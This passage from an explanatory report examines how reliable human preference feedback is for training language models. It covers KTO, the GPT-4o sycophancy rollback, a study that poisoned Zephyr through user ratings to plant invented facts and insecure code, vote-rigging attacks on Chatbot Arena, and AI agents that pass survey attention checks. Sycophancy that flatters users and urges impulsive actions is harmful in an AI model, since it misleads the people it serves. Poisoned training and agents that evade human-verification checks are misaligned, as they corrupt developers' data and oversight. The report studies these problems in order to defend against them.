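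In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed DPO. It also worked on imbalanced data, which matters because users may give far more ratings of one kind than the other. With Llama-7B, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and gave each remaining one about 13 times the weight of a bad one.

The KTO experiments simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by taking existing preference datasets and labelling each preferred answer good and each rejected one bad. In the test closest to single ratings, Mistral-7B was trained on OpenAssistant's data with only one answer per prompt. An AI judge preferred the KTO model's answers to the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. That difference is within the margins of error, but KTO used 72% less data. The experiments did not test what happens when people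 choose which answers to rate.

KTO also handles wrong labels differently. Unlike DPO, it gives the most weight to ratings of answers near the reference point and almost none to ratings that strongly contradict what the model has learned. If β × (score − reference point) is −4, a thumbs-up gets only 7% of the weight it would get at zero. This limits the damage from an accidental click, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore correct ratings that are hard to learn from.

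### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

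OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

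A small change in weighting can cause this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the ratings are added to the main signal with a weight of 0.4, the candid answer wins by 0.2. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

OpenAI's tests before the launch did not prevent the mistake. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and the model did well in its standard evaluations and in A/B tests with a small number of users. But the A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and on users' choices between answers, the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. If users like being agreed with, a more agreeable model will do well on both the tests and the training signal. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the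 company released it anyway because users seemed to like it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's account doesn't compare versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The ratings are still a plausible cause, even if everyone rated carefully and honestly. A thumbs-up records how an answer seemed at the time. A user may sincerely click it after the model praises their business plan, then discover months later that the plan was bad.

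After the incident, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is difficult for a small team to measure because few of its users may stay long enough.

### What a dishonest user could do

Most of the poisoning experiments in the previous section gave the attacker access to an existing dataset. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who is only an ordinary chatbot user, able to write prompts and rate the answers but not to write the answers or access the training data.

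The researchers used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of which the attacker supplied. In the first experiment, the attacker wanted the model to accept invented facts, including the existence of an animal called a wag. Later experiments used false financial news and code with a known security flaw.

| What the attacker planted | Attacker's ratings | Ordinary ratings | Planted answer chosen without the attack | Planted answer chosen after the attack |
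|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts (two versions of the attack) | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% and 65% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

For comparison, an attacker who could write the training examples directly got the model to choose the invented facts 97% of the time. Limiting the attacker to prompts and ratings weakened the attack but didn't prevent it. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed around 60%.

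Using five times as many ordinary ratings reduced the effect of the false news by only 12 percentage points. This fits the medicine example, where honest labels on other subjects did not contradict the false ones. But the experiment was a weak test of ordinary feedback. The researchers wanted the ordinary ratings to have little effect of their own, so they simulated them with UltraFeedback, on which Zephyr had already been trained. Fresh ratings from real users might have interfered with the attack more.

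The percentages measure how often the model gave the planted statement a higher probability than a true alternative in a multiple-choice question. They don't show how often it would repeat the falsehood in conversation. On the financial news, the model chose the false headline about a third of the time even without an attack.

A bigger question is whether one user could supply enough ratings, since the experiments had no cap per user. To provide 10% of a million ratings, an attacker would have to submit 100,000, which any service ought to notice. If the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share, a few hundred might be enough even in a large dataset, but the largest training set in these experiments contained only 11,000 ratings. With a limit of 20 ratings per account, the attacker would have needed ten accounts to plant the invented facts and 50 to plant the news. Hilel and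 colleagues tested one model and one training method. They told major providers about the weakness, and note that commercial providers may already filter out this kind of feedback.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena popularised the kind of vote that compar:IA uses, in which people choose between two unnamed models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. It was later called LMArena and is now a company called Arena. Visitors can vote for either answer or declare a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena, votes cast after the names are revealed don't count towards the official ranking.

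Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, explain how the site calculates its ratings. At first it adjusted the two models' ratings after each vote, as in chess. It now fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together, counting a tie as one win for each side. On the site's scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

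A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

Because the site fits all the ratings together, a vote can affect models that were not part of the comparison. Suppose model A is just below model B in the ranking. If B loses to C, B's rating falls, and A may overtake it without having received a vote.

The votes have uses beyond the ranking. Arena publishes some of its data and shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models on the site to help them improve those models. In an older version of its rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised these companies samples of up to 20% of the votes. In February 2026 Arena introduced Max, a system that was built on more than 5 million votes and sends each prompt to the model most likely to answer it well.

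The data is also worth a lot of money. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) ("AI testing platform Arena's valuation nearly doubles in ten months to $3.1 billion") reports that Arena sells analyses of models based on its users' feedback, and that its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. A false vote on the site can therefore mislead people choosing a model, and can also enter the data developers use to build the next one.

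### How many false votes it takes

Arena hides the models' names partly so that people can't vote for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study by researchers at Google and several universities, found that this protection is weak because models have recognisable writing habits. A simple classifier could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a particular model.

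The researchers then used past votes to simulate an attacker who identifies the target model correctly 95% of the time. The simulation left out the site's bot protections. Six of the eight possible one-place moves within the top five took fewer than 1,000 false votes. The attacker had to submit far more prompts than votes because the target model rarely appeared.

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
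|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Min and colleagues found a more efficient attack that exploits the links between models' ratings. Their simulated attacker voted in every comparison, including those without the model it was promoting. They tested this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models and report that adding hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank.

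Their main tests used many more votes than that. With 20,000 false votes, models rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only for the chosen model. Models still rose at least five places when the chosen model never appeared in a comparison. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

A rise of ten places may be less dramatic than it sounds, since the model started 92nd out of 129 in several of these tests, and low-ranked models are easier to move because they usually have fewer votes. Min and colleagues also ran a smaller simulation with 25 models, in which the attacker had to identify the models and did not know how often each would appear. An attacker with access to past votes raised the target model by five places on average, and one who could see only the published ratings raised it by three. Open voting data lets outsiders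 audit the ranking, but in this test it also helped the attacker.

Both teams worked on copies of the data and did not change the real ranking. In a note in the Google and university researchers' paper, the site's operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

### What the defences cost an attacker

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates the cost of an attack by adding three items:

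cost = (number of accounts × price per account) + (number of actions × price per action) + cost of building the classifier

With no defences, one account would be enough and each action would cost almost nothing, so the total would be about $440, almost all of it for the classifier. Arena was never that exposed, because it already used Cloudflare's bot protection, limited how fast people could act, and looked for malicious users. The researchers told the operators about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them on further measures. When the paper came out in January 2025, the operators were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots.

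Logins and rate limits work best together. For example, the move from 5th place to 4th needs 18,000 prompts. If each account could submit 100 prompts and cost $5 to obtain, the attacker would need 180 accounts, for $900. These prices are only illustrative, but they suggest that limits on accounts would deter a prankster but not a company with a model to promote.

Ignoring votes on repeated prompts could make an attack much more expensive. The researchers' classifier worked on one prompt at a time, and they estimate that preparing each new prompt would cost $2.20. At that price, the same move would cost $39,600, and a rise from 5th to 1st would cost about $453,000. The real figures could be much lower, because Min and colleagues trained a classifier that worked even on prompts it had not seen. A model's maker, which has the most to gain from rigging the vote, would also recognise its answers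 more easily than an outsider would, so it could have the lowest costs.

Looking for suspicious voting patterns catches crude attackers. It works less well against someone who votes according to the public ranking whenever the model they are targeting is absent, because most of their votes look normal. To catch such attackers, the operators could publish slightly inaccurate ratings and look for people whose votes match the errors. In tests, larger errors made attackers easier to detect but also made the published ranking less accurate.

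Min and colleagues tried discarding any vote that went against a clear favourite. The strictest setting removed every defeat of a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, but the attacker still gained six or seven places. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, this filter also deletes the 25% of honest votes that favour the weaker model, which makes the stronger one look unbeatable.

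None of these measures would stop an attacker who hired enough real people to vote. Logins may also discourage honest visitors or change how they behave.

Arena's current published policy mostly regulates model makers. It has no rules on bots, logins or the number of votes, and the site's help page invites visitors to vote as often as they like. Arena may still apply automatic limits.

### Winning without a false vote

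A company can also climb the ranking by giving voters what they like. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which reached second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the version Meta released to the public did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers voters had seen. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. They released more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves.

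Meta had tuned a model to give answers people prefer, as RLHF is meant to do. But voters were judging a model that the public could not get. They were also comparing single conversations, and people who enjoy an exuberant answer once may tire of the style after a month.

Companies can also test many versions in private and publish only the best, which gives them an advantage through luck alone. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study quoted in Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*, identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each got 1,000 votes against opponents of the same strength, a typical rating would be wrong by about 11 points, and the highest would be about 22 points too high on average.

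LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that this advantage quickly disappears as the chosen model receives fresh votes. The part due to luck does disappear, but the model's developer keeps what it has learned about voters' tastes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that closed models from large companies appeared in more comparisons than open models, which gave those companies more data to learn from.

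The researchers behind the study wanted the site to keep every tested version visible and to limit how many each company could enter, according to The Decoder. Arena adopted neither proposal in full. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, companies may still test several private versions and withdraw them. Other rules deal with the problems that the Llama 4 episode exposed:

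- A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it can appear in the ranking.
- If a company tests a model privately and then releases it, the score remains preliminary until the public version has collected enough new votes.
- A company that wants a score published before the release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model.
- Every comparison must include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of comparisons must involve only such models.

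*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposed that the site release all its data, so that no company would have an advantage in learning what voters like. This would make the contest fairer, but it would also help every company tune its models to the same voters. The ranking might then be a worse measure of how useful the models are to anyone else.

### Estimating how carefully each user chooses

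Someone who wants to train on public clicks has to decide whose clicks to keep. The usual checks don't work well because a company can't easily slip a gold question into a conversation the user has started, or ask the user to judge the same answers again. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest an alternative for services such as ChatGPT that sometimes show two answers and ask which is better. The company would generate the answers with two models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than not, while people who click at random should choose it half the time.

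Cai and Li give each user an attentiveness between 0 and 1. If attentive users choose the stronger model with probability μ, then

P(user chooses the stronger model) = 0.5 + attentiveness × (μ − 0.5)

If μ is 0.7, a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. Cai and Li use an algorithm that alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users. The company then trains only on labels from users whose estimated attentiveness is above a chosen level. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the tuned models in their experiments.

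Clicks alone are not enough to estimate μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or barely attentive (0.2) with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples, but a sample that small gives an imprecise estimate. With 50 examples and a true value of 0.7, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.57 to 0.83. The estimated attentiveness of the same user would then range from 0.3 to the maximum of 1.

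Like the earlier check on agreement between annotators, the method needs many choices from each person. If μ is 0.7, a cut-off of 13 in 20 would wrongly reject 23% of attentive users, while a cut-off of 61 in 100 would reject about 2%. A popular chatbot might collect that many choices from its regular users, but a small service or a site without accounts probably could not.

In their main analysis, Cai and Li assume that μ is the same for everyone. Where it isn't, they suggest grouping users or taking account of their prompts, since the stronger model may have a large lead in programming and none in poetry. Like other filters, this one can discard honest people with unusual tastes, such as a user who reads everything closely but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers. Someone who lies about one subject and chooses carefully on all the others would look attentive and keep full influence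 over the model.

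## Which checks and payments get honest work from annotators?

Enough test questions and repeated labels will catch most people who click at random. These checks are much less effective against annotators who copy a chatbot, because a chatbot gets most test questions right and two people who copy the same one agree with each other. Economists have worked out how bonuses could reward careful labelling, but there is little evidence yet that bonuses improve real preference data.

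### Checking who the annotators are

Identity checks tie an account to a real person, usually through an official document. According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the platform combines them with more than 110 pre-screening checks and bot-detection software. If its bot checks flag a submission as the work of an AI agent (a program that completes the study by itself), the researcher gets double the cost back as credit. The researcher gets no credit for agents the checks miss, and the guarantee doesn't cover people who ask a chatbot for help.

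An identity document also proves only who opened the account, and someone else may have bought or rented that account since. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman concluded that apparent bots are often people in other countries who speak little English and want to earn money. Bot-detection software would let them through. Stricter checks can also shut out careful workers, as happened when Outlier began demanding identity documents.

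### Entry tests

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, followed what they considered best practice on Mechanical Turk. Applicants needed an approval rate of at least 98% over 3,000 or more past tasks. They then earned $1 for a test in which they watched a tutorial, read the instructions and labelled a sample text. The researchers admitted 800 of those who passed, so the test cost at least $800 before Amazon's fee.

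In the main task, 415 of these workers sorted 3,177 pieces of text from 200 medical abstracts into five categories, such as background and method. Most were right only 20–30% of the time, and guessing would have scored about 20%. The task was difficult, and even a computer scientist who knew the categories well matched the medical expert's labels only 86% of the time. But the workers' scores suggest that many who had passed the test stopped trying afterwards.

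An entry test is easy to recognise, so applicants can take unusual care over it or get someone else to do it. It can also reject people who would have improved with practice. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), workers who labelled more examples were generally more accurate, although this could be because better workers stayed longer.

### Gold questions

To check whether annotators are still trying, the developer mixes gold questions (comparisons with known answers) into their ordinary work. The developer then drops or retrains those who score below a cut-off.

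With only a few gold questions, luck strongly affects who passes. A cut-off of 8 correct out of 10 passes 5.5% of people who toss a coin and rejects 18% of careful annotators who are right 85% of the time. The table also includes people who judge half the comparisons carefully and click at random on the rest.

| Cut-off | Coin-tossers who pass | Half-careful annotators who pass | Careful annotators rejected |
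|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 32% | 18% |
| 21 of 30 | 2.1% | 47% | 1% |
| 23 of 30 | 0.3% | 19% | 7% |

At $1 per comparison, 30 gold questions cost $30 for each annotator. A project with 10,000 comparisons would spend $300 on them if it hired ten people and $3,000 if it hired a hundred. Giving more work to fewer people is therefore cheaper, but it conflicts with the advice to spread the work so that no malicious annotator controls much of it.

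Some preference pairs make bad gold questions because neither answer is clearly better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give the example of two adequate answers to "What is the history of the bed?" They recommend questions that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. To find such questions, they run an existing reward model over the unlabelled pairs and select the ones it is most certain about, which people can then check. On most of the six datasets they tried, when they took the 10% of pairs the reward model was most certain about, it agreed with the recorded label on more than 90% of them.

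Liu and colleagues tested the approach on 90 Prolific workers, who each judged which of two answers was safer in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were gold questions. For half the workers, these looked like any other comparison, and for the other half, they contained an instruction to choose a particular answer. Workers who got both ordinary-looking gold questions right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven comparisons, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. Among workers whose gold questions contained instructions, the corresponding figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

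Gold questions that blend in therefore seem to separate good work from bad somewhat better, but the groups were small. The researchers had also chosen the other seven comparisons for their clear answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about comparisons between answers of similar quality. An annotator who can tell which of two answers helps a smuggler may still be a poor judge of two competent legal explanations.

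Annotators who compare notes can learn to recognise gold questions that a project reuses, so the project needs a steady supply of new ones. Chatbot use is harder to guard against, because a chatbot is more likely to answer a gold question correctly when the right answer is clear. An annotator who copies a chatbot may therefore pass more reliably than one who works carefully without it.

### Paying for effort

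A developer can also tie pay to the gold questions. Suppose a batch of 100 comparisons, including gold questions, pays up to $100. A careful annotator takes 400 minutes to finish it, while someone who clicks at random takes 50. If the annotator values time at $15 an hour, clicking at random saves time worth $87.50.

With the 8-of-10 test, careful work raises the chance of passing by about 77 percentage points. Even if the whole $100 depended on passing, careful work would raise average pay by only $77, so clicking at random would still be worthwhile. Under this scheme, 18% of careful annotators would also lose a day's pay. With the 21-of-30 test, a guaranteed $9 plus a $91 bonus for passing would be enough to make careful work pay better than random clicking.

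Annotators could still profit from answering some comparisons carelessly. Clicking at random on 20 of the 100 comparisons saves 70 minutes, worth $17.50, and lowers the chance of passing only from 99% to 90%, which costs less than $9 on average. Fear of losing future work probably deters many people.

Liu and colleagues analyse this kind of behaviour mathematically, as do Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *How Humans Help LLMs*. Adding a few test items would quickly make a pass mark reliable if effort were fixed, but annotators who know the pass mark can ease off until they are only just above it. The developer's loss, compared with seeing everyone's effort directly, then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test items. If pay instead rises steadily with the score, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that no contract can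 beat this rate. Quadrupling the number of items cuts the loss by three-quarters under steady pay, but by only a little more than half under a pass mark.

These results assume that annotators dislike risk and understand exactly how effort affects their pay. The Prolific experiment doesn't test them, because it offered every worker the same bonus, worth half the base payment. A fair test would offer the bonus to a random half of annotators and compare the two groups' labels.

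### Several labels for each comparison

Having several annotators label the same item provides a check that doesn't require known answers. If three independent annotators are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time, at triple the cost. With five annotators, it would be right 84% of the time. If the annotators all consult the same chatbot, the extra labels add nothing.

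A project whose main aim is to find unreliable annotators can collect repeat labels for just some of its comparisons. Giving 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons to three people instead of one would cost an extra $2,000 at $1 per label.

Unlike a majority vote, the Dawid-Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates each annotator's accuracy from the pattern of agreement and gives better annotators more weight. A simple version works like this:

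1. For each comparison, take the share of annotators who chose A as a first estimate of the probability that A is right.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy as the average probability that their choices were right.
3. Recalculate the probabilities for each comparison, giving more weight to annotators with higher estimated accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose step 2 gives three annotators accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The most accurate one chooses A and the others choose B. If A is right, the probability of these choices is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is right, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. Assuming A and B were equally likely at first, A has an 80% chance of being right, although two of the three annotators chose B. When the method returns to step 2, this comparison adds 0.8 to the first annotator's running total and 0.2 to each of the others'.

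The full Dawid-Skene method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, such as labelling a method as a finding. The simpler version, often called one-coin Dawid-Skene, gives each annotator a single accuracy.

Weighting labels statistically can improve accuracy far more than removing poor workers does. He et al. collected 20 labels for each piece of text through each of two interfaces. With the more advanced interface, which had a time lock to stop people rushing, a majority vote was right only 44.2% of the time. One-coin Dawid-Skene, a statistical weighting method, reached 81.5% after the researchers removed everyone they had caught doing poor work. With the basic interface, majority votes were right 47.7% of the time with all workers included and 52.2% after removals, compared with 66.3% and 67.1% for Dawid-Skene.

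GPT-4 scored 83.6%, higher than the best of these results. The labels from both interfaces cost $16.94 per abstract, while ten runs of GPT-4 cost $0.61.

Those figures come from a task that had right answers and 20 labels per item. Most preference projects collect one to three labels per item, which leaves much less data for estimation. Dawid-Skene also treats disagreement as error. If the public is split 73 to 27, the method gives the minority low accuracy scores and pushes the result towards a single verdict. If several annotators copy the same chatbot, their constant agreement makes them look like the most accurate in the project.

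### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays people according to how informative their answers are about other people's answers. It does not simply pay for agreement, because annotators could then earn the most by all choosing answer A every time. One version, called correlated agreement, subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. For a choice between two answers, the score is roughly

score = agreement on the same comparison − agreement between answers to different comparisons

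Suppose two careful annotators agree on 73% of the comparisons they share, and their answers to unrelated comparisons match 50% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.23. Someone who always chooses A matches other people equally often on shared and unrelated comparisons, so they score zero, as does someone who tosses a coin. But two people who copy the same chatbot might agree 95% of the time and score 0.45, almost twice as much as the careful pair.

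Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted the method to deal with annotators who copy a chatbot. The developer first has a chatbot label the comparisons, then scores annotators only within sets of comparisons to which the chatbot gave the same answer. If the chatbot chose A throughout a set, people who copied it did too. They agree with each other as often on different comparisons as on the same one, so their score falls to zero.

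Careful annotators can still earn a positive score because their answers contain information that the chatbot's do not. Suppose the chatbot chose A in 100 comparisons, but A is the better answer in 70 of them and B in the other 30. Two annotators who are each right 85% of the time give matching answers about 75% of the time when they judge the same comparison and 54% of the time when they judge different ones. Their score is the difference, 0.21.

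To rule out every form of cheating, the developer's chatbot labels would have to account for nearly everything that the cheats' labels share with each other and with careful answers. Zhang and colleagues tested five language models and found that their labels generally didn't do this. Even two sets of labels from the same model shared something that a third set did not explain.

A weaker condition is enough to deter people who copy or guess on some comparisons and work honestly on the rest. After the scoring accounts for the developer's chatbot, two people's own answers must have more in common than one person's own answers have with a copied set, or than two copied sets have with each other. The condition held when the developer and the cheats used the same model, but less reliably when they used different ones. It doesn't protect against someone who judges each comparison and then blends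 that judgement with the chatbot's answer.

The researchers tested the method on 10,461 preference comparisons, replacing some of the annotators with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% gave the most common label nine times in ten. On average, a randomly chosen original annotator outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time under the new method, 70% under ordinary correlated agreement and 68% under Dawid-Skene. The new method stayed at about 77% or higher in nine simulated crowds out of ten. In the worst tenth of crowds, the older methods fell to 43% or less, so they tended to rank the cheats above the original annotators.

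On three datasets about offensive comments, the new method beat ordinary correlated agreement by only one or two percentage points. Dawid-Skene often worked better when none of the cheats used a chatbot. In most tests, the new method outperformed ordinary correlated agreement if the developer had chatbot labels for half the comparisons. Those labels would cost less than $50 for a project of 10,000 comparisons.

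An average of 85% is too low to justify automatic bans. Some original annotators scored below the typical cheat, perhaps because they had difficult comparisons or were cheating themselves. Careful people with unusual tastes could also score badly. Nobody's pay depended on the scores, so the experiment tested the method as a detector and not as an incentive. The study also used old models. If a newer chatbot predicts people's choices almost as well as another person does, honest annotators have little extra information to be paid for.

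### Asking the same person twice

Some checks avoid comparing people with one another. *How Humans Help LLMs* suggests showing an annotator some comparisons twice and counting how often the answers match. In its model,

P(same answer twice) = 0.5 + (share of comparisons judged carefully × (1 − δ)) / 2

Here δ measures how unstable a careful person's answers are, from 0 (always the same) to 1 (no better than chance). If δ is 0.1, someone who is always careful gives the same answer 95% of the time, and someone who is careful on 80% of comparisons does so 86% of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 110 repeated comparisons.

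The method works well only if careful people are consistent. In the small retest of ChatGPT users, people repeated their choice 68% of the time. If they were all careful, δ was 0.64. The two annotators would then repeat their own choices 68% and 64% of the time, and it would take about 1,900 repeats to tell them apart. Repeating comparisons sooner might give more consistent answers, but people might also remember what they chose.

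An annotator with unusual tastes can pass this check, which is an advantage over gold questions and majority votes. But so can someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either, or who asks a chatbot that answers the same way each time.

### Watching and discouraging chatbot use

Developers can also record how quickly annotators answer and whether they paste text. Very fast answers are a reasonable sign of low effort, whether or not the annotator used a chatbot, but annotators can wait before clicking to look careful. Pasted text is informative only when the task involves writing.

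Many researchers try to prevent chatbot use instead of detecting it. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 31 researchers had noticed chatbot use despite taking precautions. Of these, 21 had warned workers, 19 had used attention checks (questions that test whether people are reading), ten had disabled copying and pasting, and six had used CAPTCHAs. The survey can't show how much chatbot use these measures prevented.

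The best experiment on preventing crowd workers from using language models dates from July 2023. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked 720 Prolific workers to summarise medical abstracts. They randomly varied the instructions and how easy it was to copy the text, then used a classifier to estimate the share of summaries that came from a language model.

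| Instruction | Ordinary text | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Hint that the work should be the person's own | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use a chatbot | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut the estimated rate by more than 40%. The hint alone had no clear effect. Each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so small differences between cells mean little.

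The precautions had drawbacks. Among summaries that the classifier labelled as human, those from workers who had received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords. Disabling copying also removes a useful clue. In an earlier round of the same task, the classifier attributed 55% of summaries to a language model when the worker had copied text, compared with 9% when the worker had not. Asking workers afterwards is unreliable, since only 11 of 31 workers with especially strong signs of chatbot use, such as text pasted from ChatGPT's website, admitted it.

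Chatbots can now read images and users' screens, so these obstacles are probably weaker than they were in 2023. They also matter less for preference labels, which involve no pasting. Prolific's detector has a similar gap because, according to Sehgal and colleagues, it examines written answers but not choices or other fixed responses.

### Reading the work

Human review can catch problems that automatic checks miss, but it takes a lot of time. Nahum and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to decide whether one text was factually consistent with another and to explain each decision. They blocked copying, required workers to have an approval rate of at least 97%, and read every submission. They rejected 1,163 of the 2,363 submissions (49.2%). Common reasons were meaningless explanations, explanations copied from the task, and explanations that contradicted the worker's own label.

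Each rejected example went back to the workers, and it took about five rounds to get three approved labels for each of the 400 examples. The workers' pay and fees came to $572, including two small pilots but not the researchers' time. Approved submissions took three minutes on average, while rejected ones took about 1 minute 40 seconds.

Even the approved labels were poor. The three workers agreed unanimously on only 40.8% of examples, and their agreement was close to chance. When all three called a text consistent, they were wrong 37.9% of the time. Reviewers had mainly checked the explanations, so a worker could guess a label and pass by justifying it plausibly. The researchers had deliberately hired people without special training, and trained annotators might do much better. The 49.2% rejected could include honest people who explained their labels badly, so it is not an estimate of cheating.

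An ordinary preference label comes without an explanation, so a reviewer can check it only by judging the comparison again. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates that, on three of four preference datasets, a reviewer would need to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator to distinguish careful work from partly careless work with reasonable confidence. Many comparisons in those datasets were close calls, on which careful people often disagree. A developer who could pay experts to check that many labels per annotator could have them do much of the labelling instead.

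### After AI agents learned to pass attention checks

Attention checks usually give an explicit instruction, such as "select the second option". They were designed to catch people who don't read the instructions, and combining several kinds of check catches more of them, according to earlier work cited in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026). But AI agents do read the instructions, and the one built for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) passed 99.8% of checks, including logic puzzles and questions meant to expose machines, over 6,000 trials.

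Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others overstate the danger and conflate different risks. Their group includes a Prolific employee and a former adviser to the company, but the observed rate of ChatGPT use on the platform, about 1% of submissions, supports their view for now. Relying on the checks is still risky, because an agent can pass them.

Newer methods look for patterns across a person's answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that existing detectors could recognise answers written entirely by a chatbot, but did little better than chance when an agent completed the survey posing as an invented person. Combining four behavioural cues from all of a respondent's answers raised accuracy from 0.61 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

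In *Learning to Pay Attention*, Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis (2026) look for inattentive people by checking whether their answers fit together. Across nine datasets, this worked best on surveys with several overlapping questions. Preference comparisons are mostly unrelated to one another, so a developer would have to add related ones to use this method.

Other researchers have tried many checks at once. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) tested AI agents on a survey with eighteen checks, because someone who asks a chatbot about a few questions leaves different traces from someone who has it complete the whole survey. In opinion polling, Mercer's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) found that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data, but that no single method does so reliably.

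A test of human eyesight may be harder for software to pass. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), people read a value hidden in a moving image. Of 182 managers on Prolific, 181 got it right, in an average of 10.7 seconds, so the test is quick and rejects very few people. But passing it proves only that someone was at the screen for those few seconds, and they can then let an agent choose between the answers.

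## Can training methods or AI judges make up for bad labels?

Training methods can compensate for random errors in the labels if most labels are right and the developer can estimate the error rate. They are much less effective when errors cluster on one subject or are all biased in the same direction. A language model can clean a dataset or replace the annotators, but the model trained on its judgments then depends on that judge and the people who built it.

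### What random errors do to the scores

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and slips reverse a share e of the labels. The dataset then shows A winning at a rate of

observed rate = p × (1 − 2e) + e

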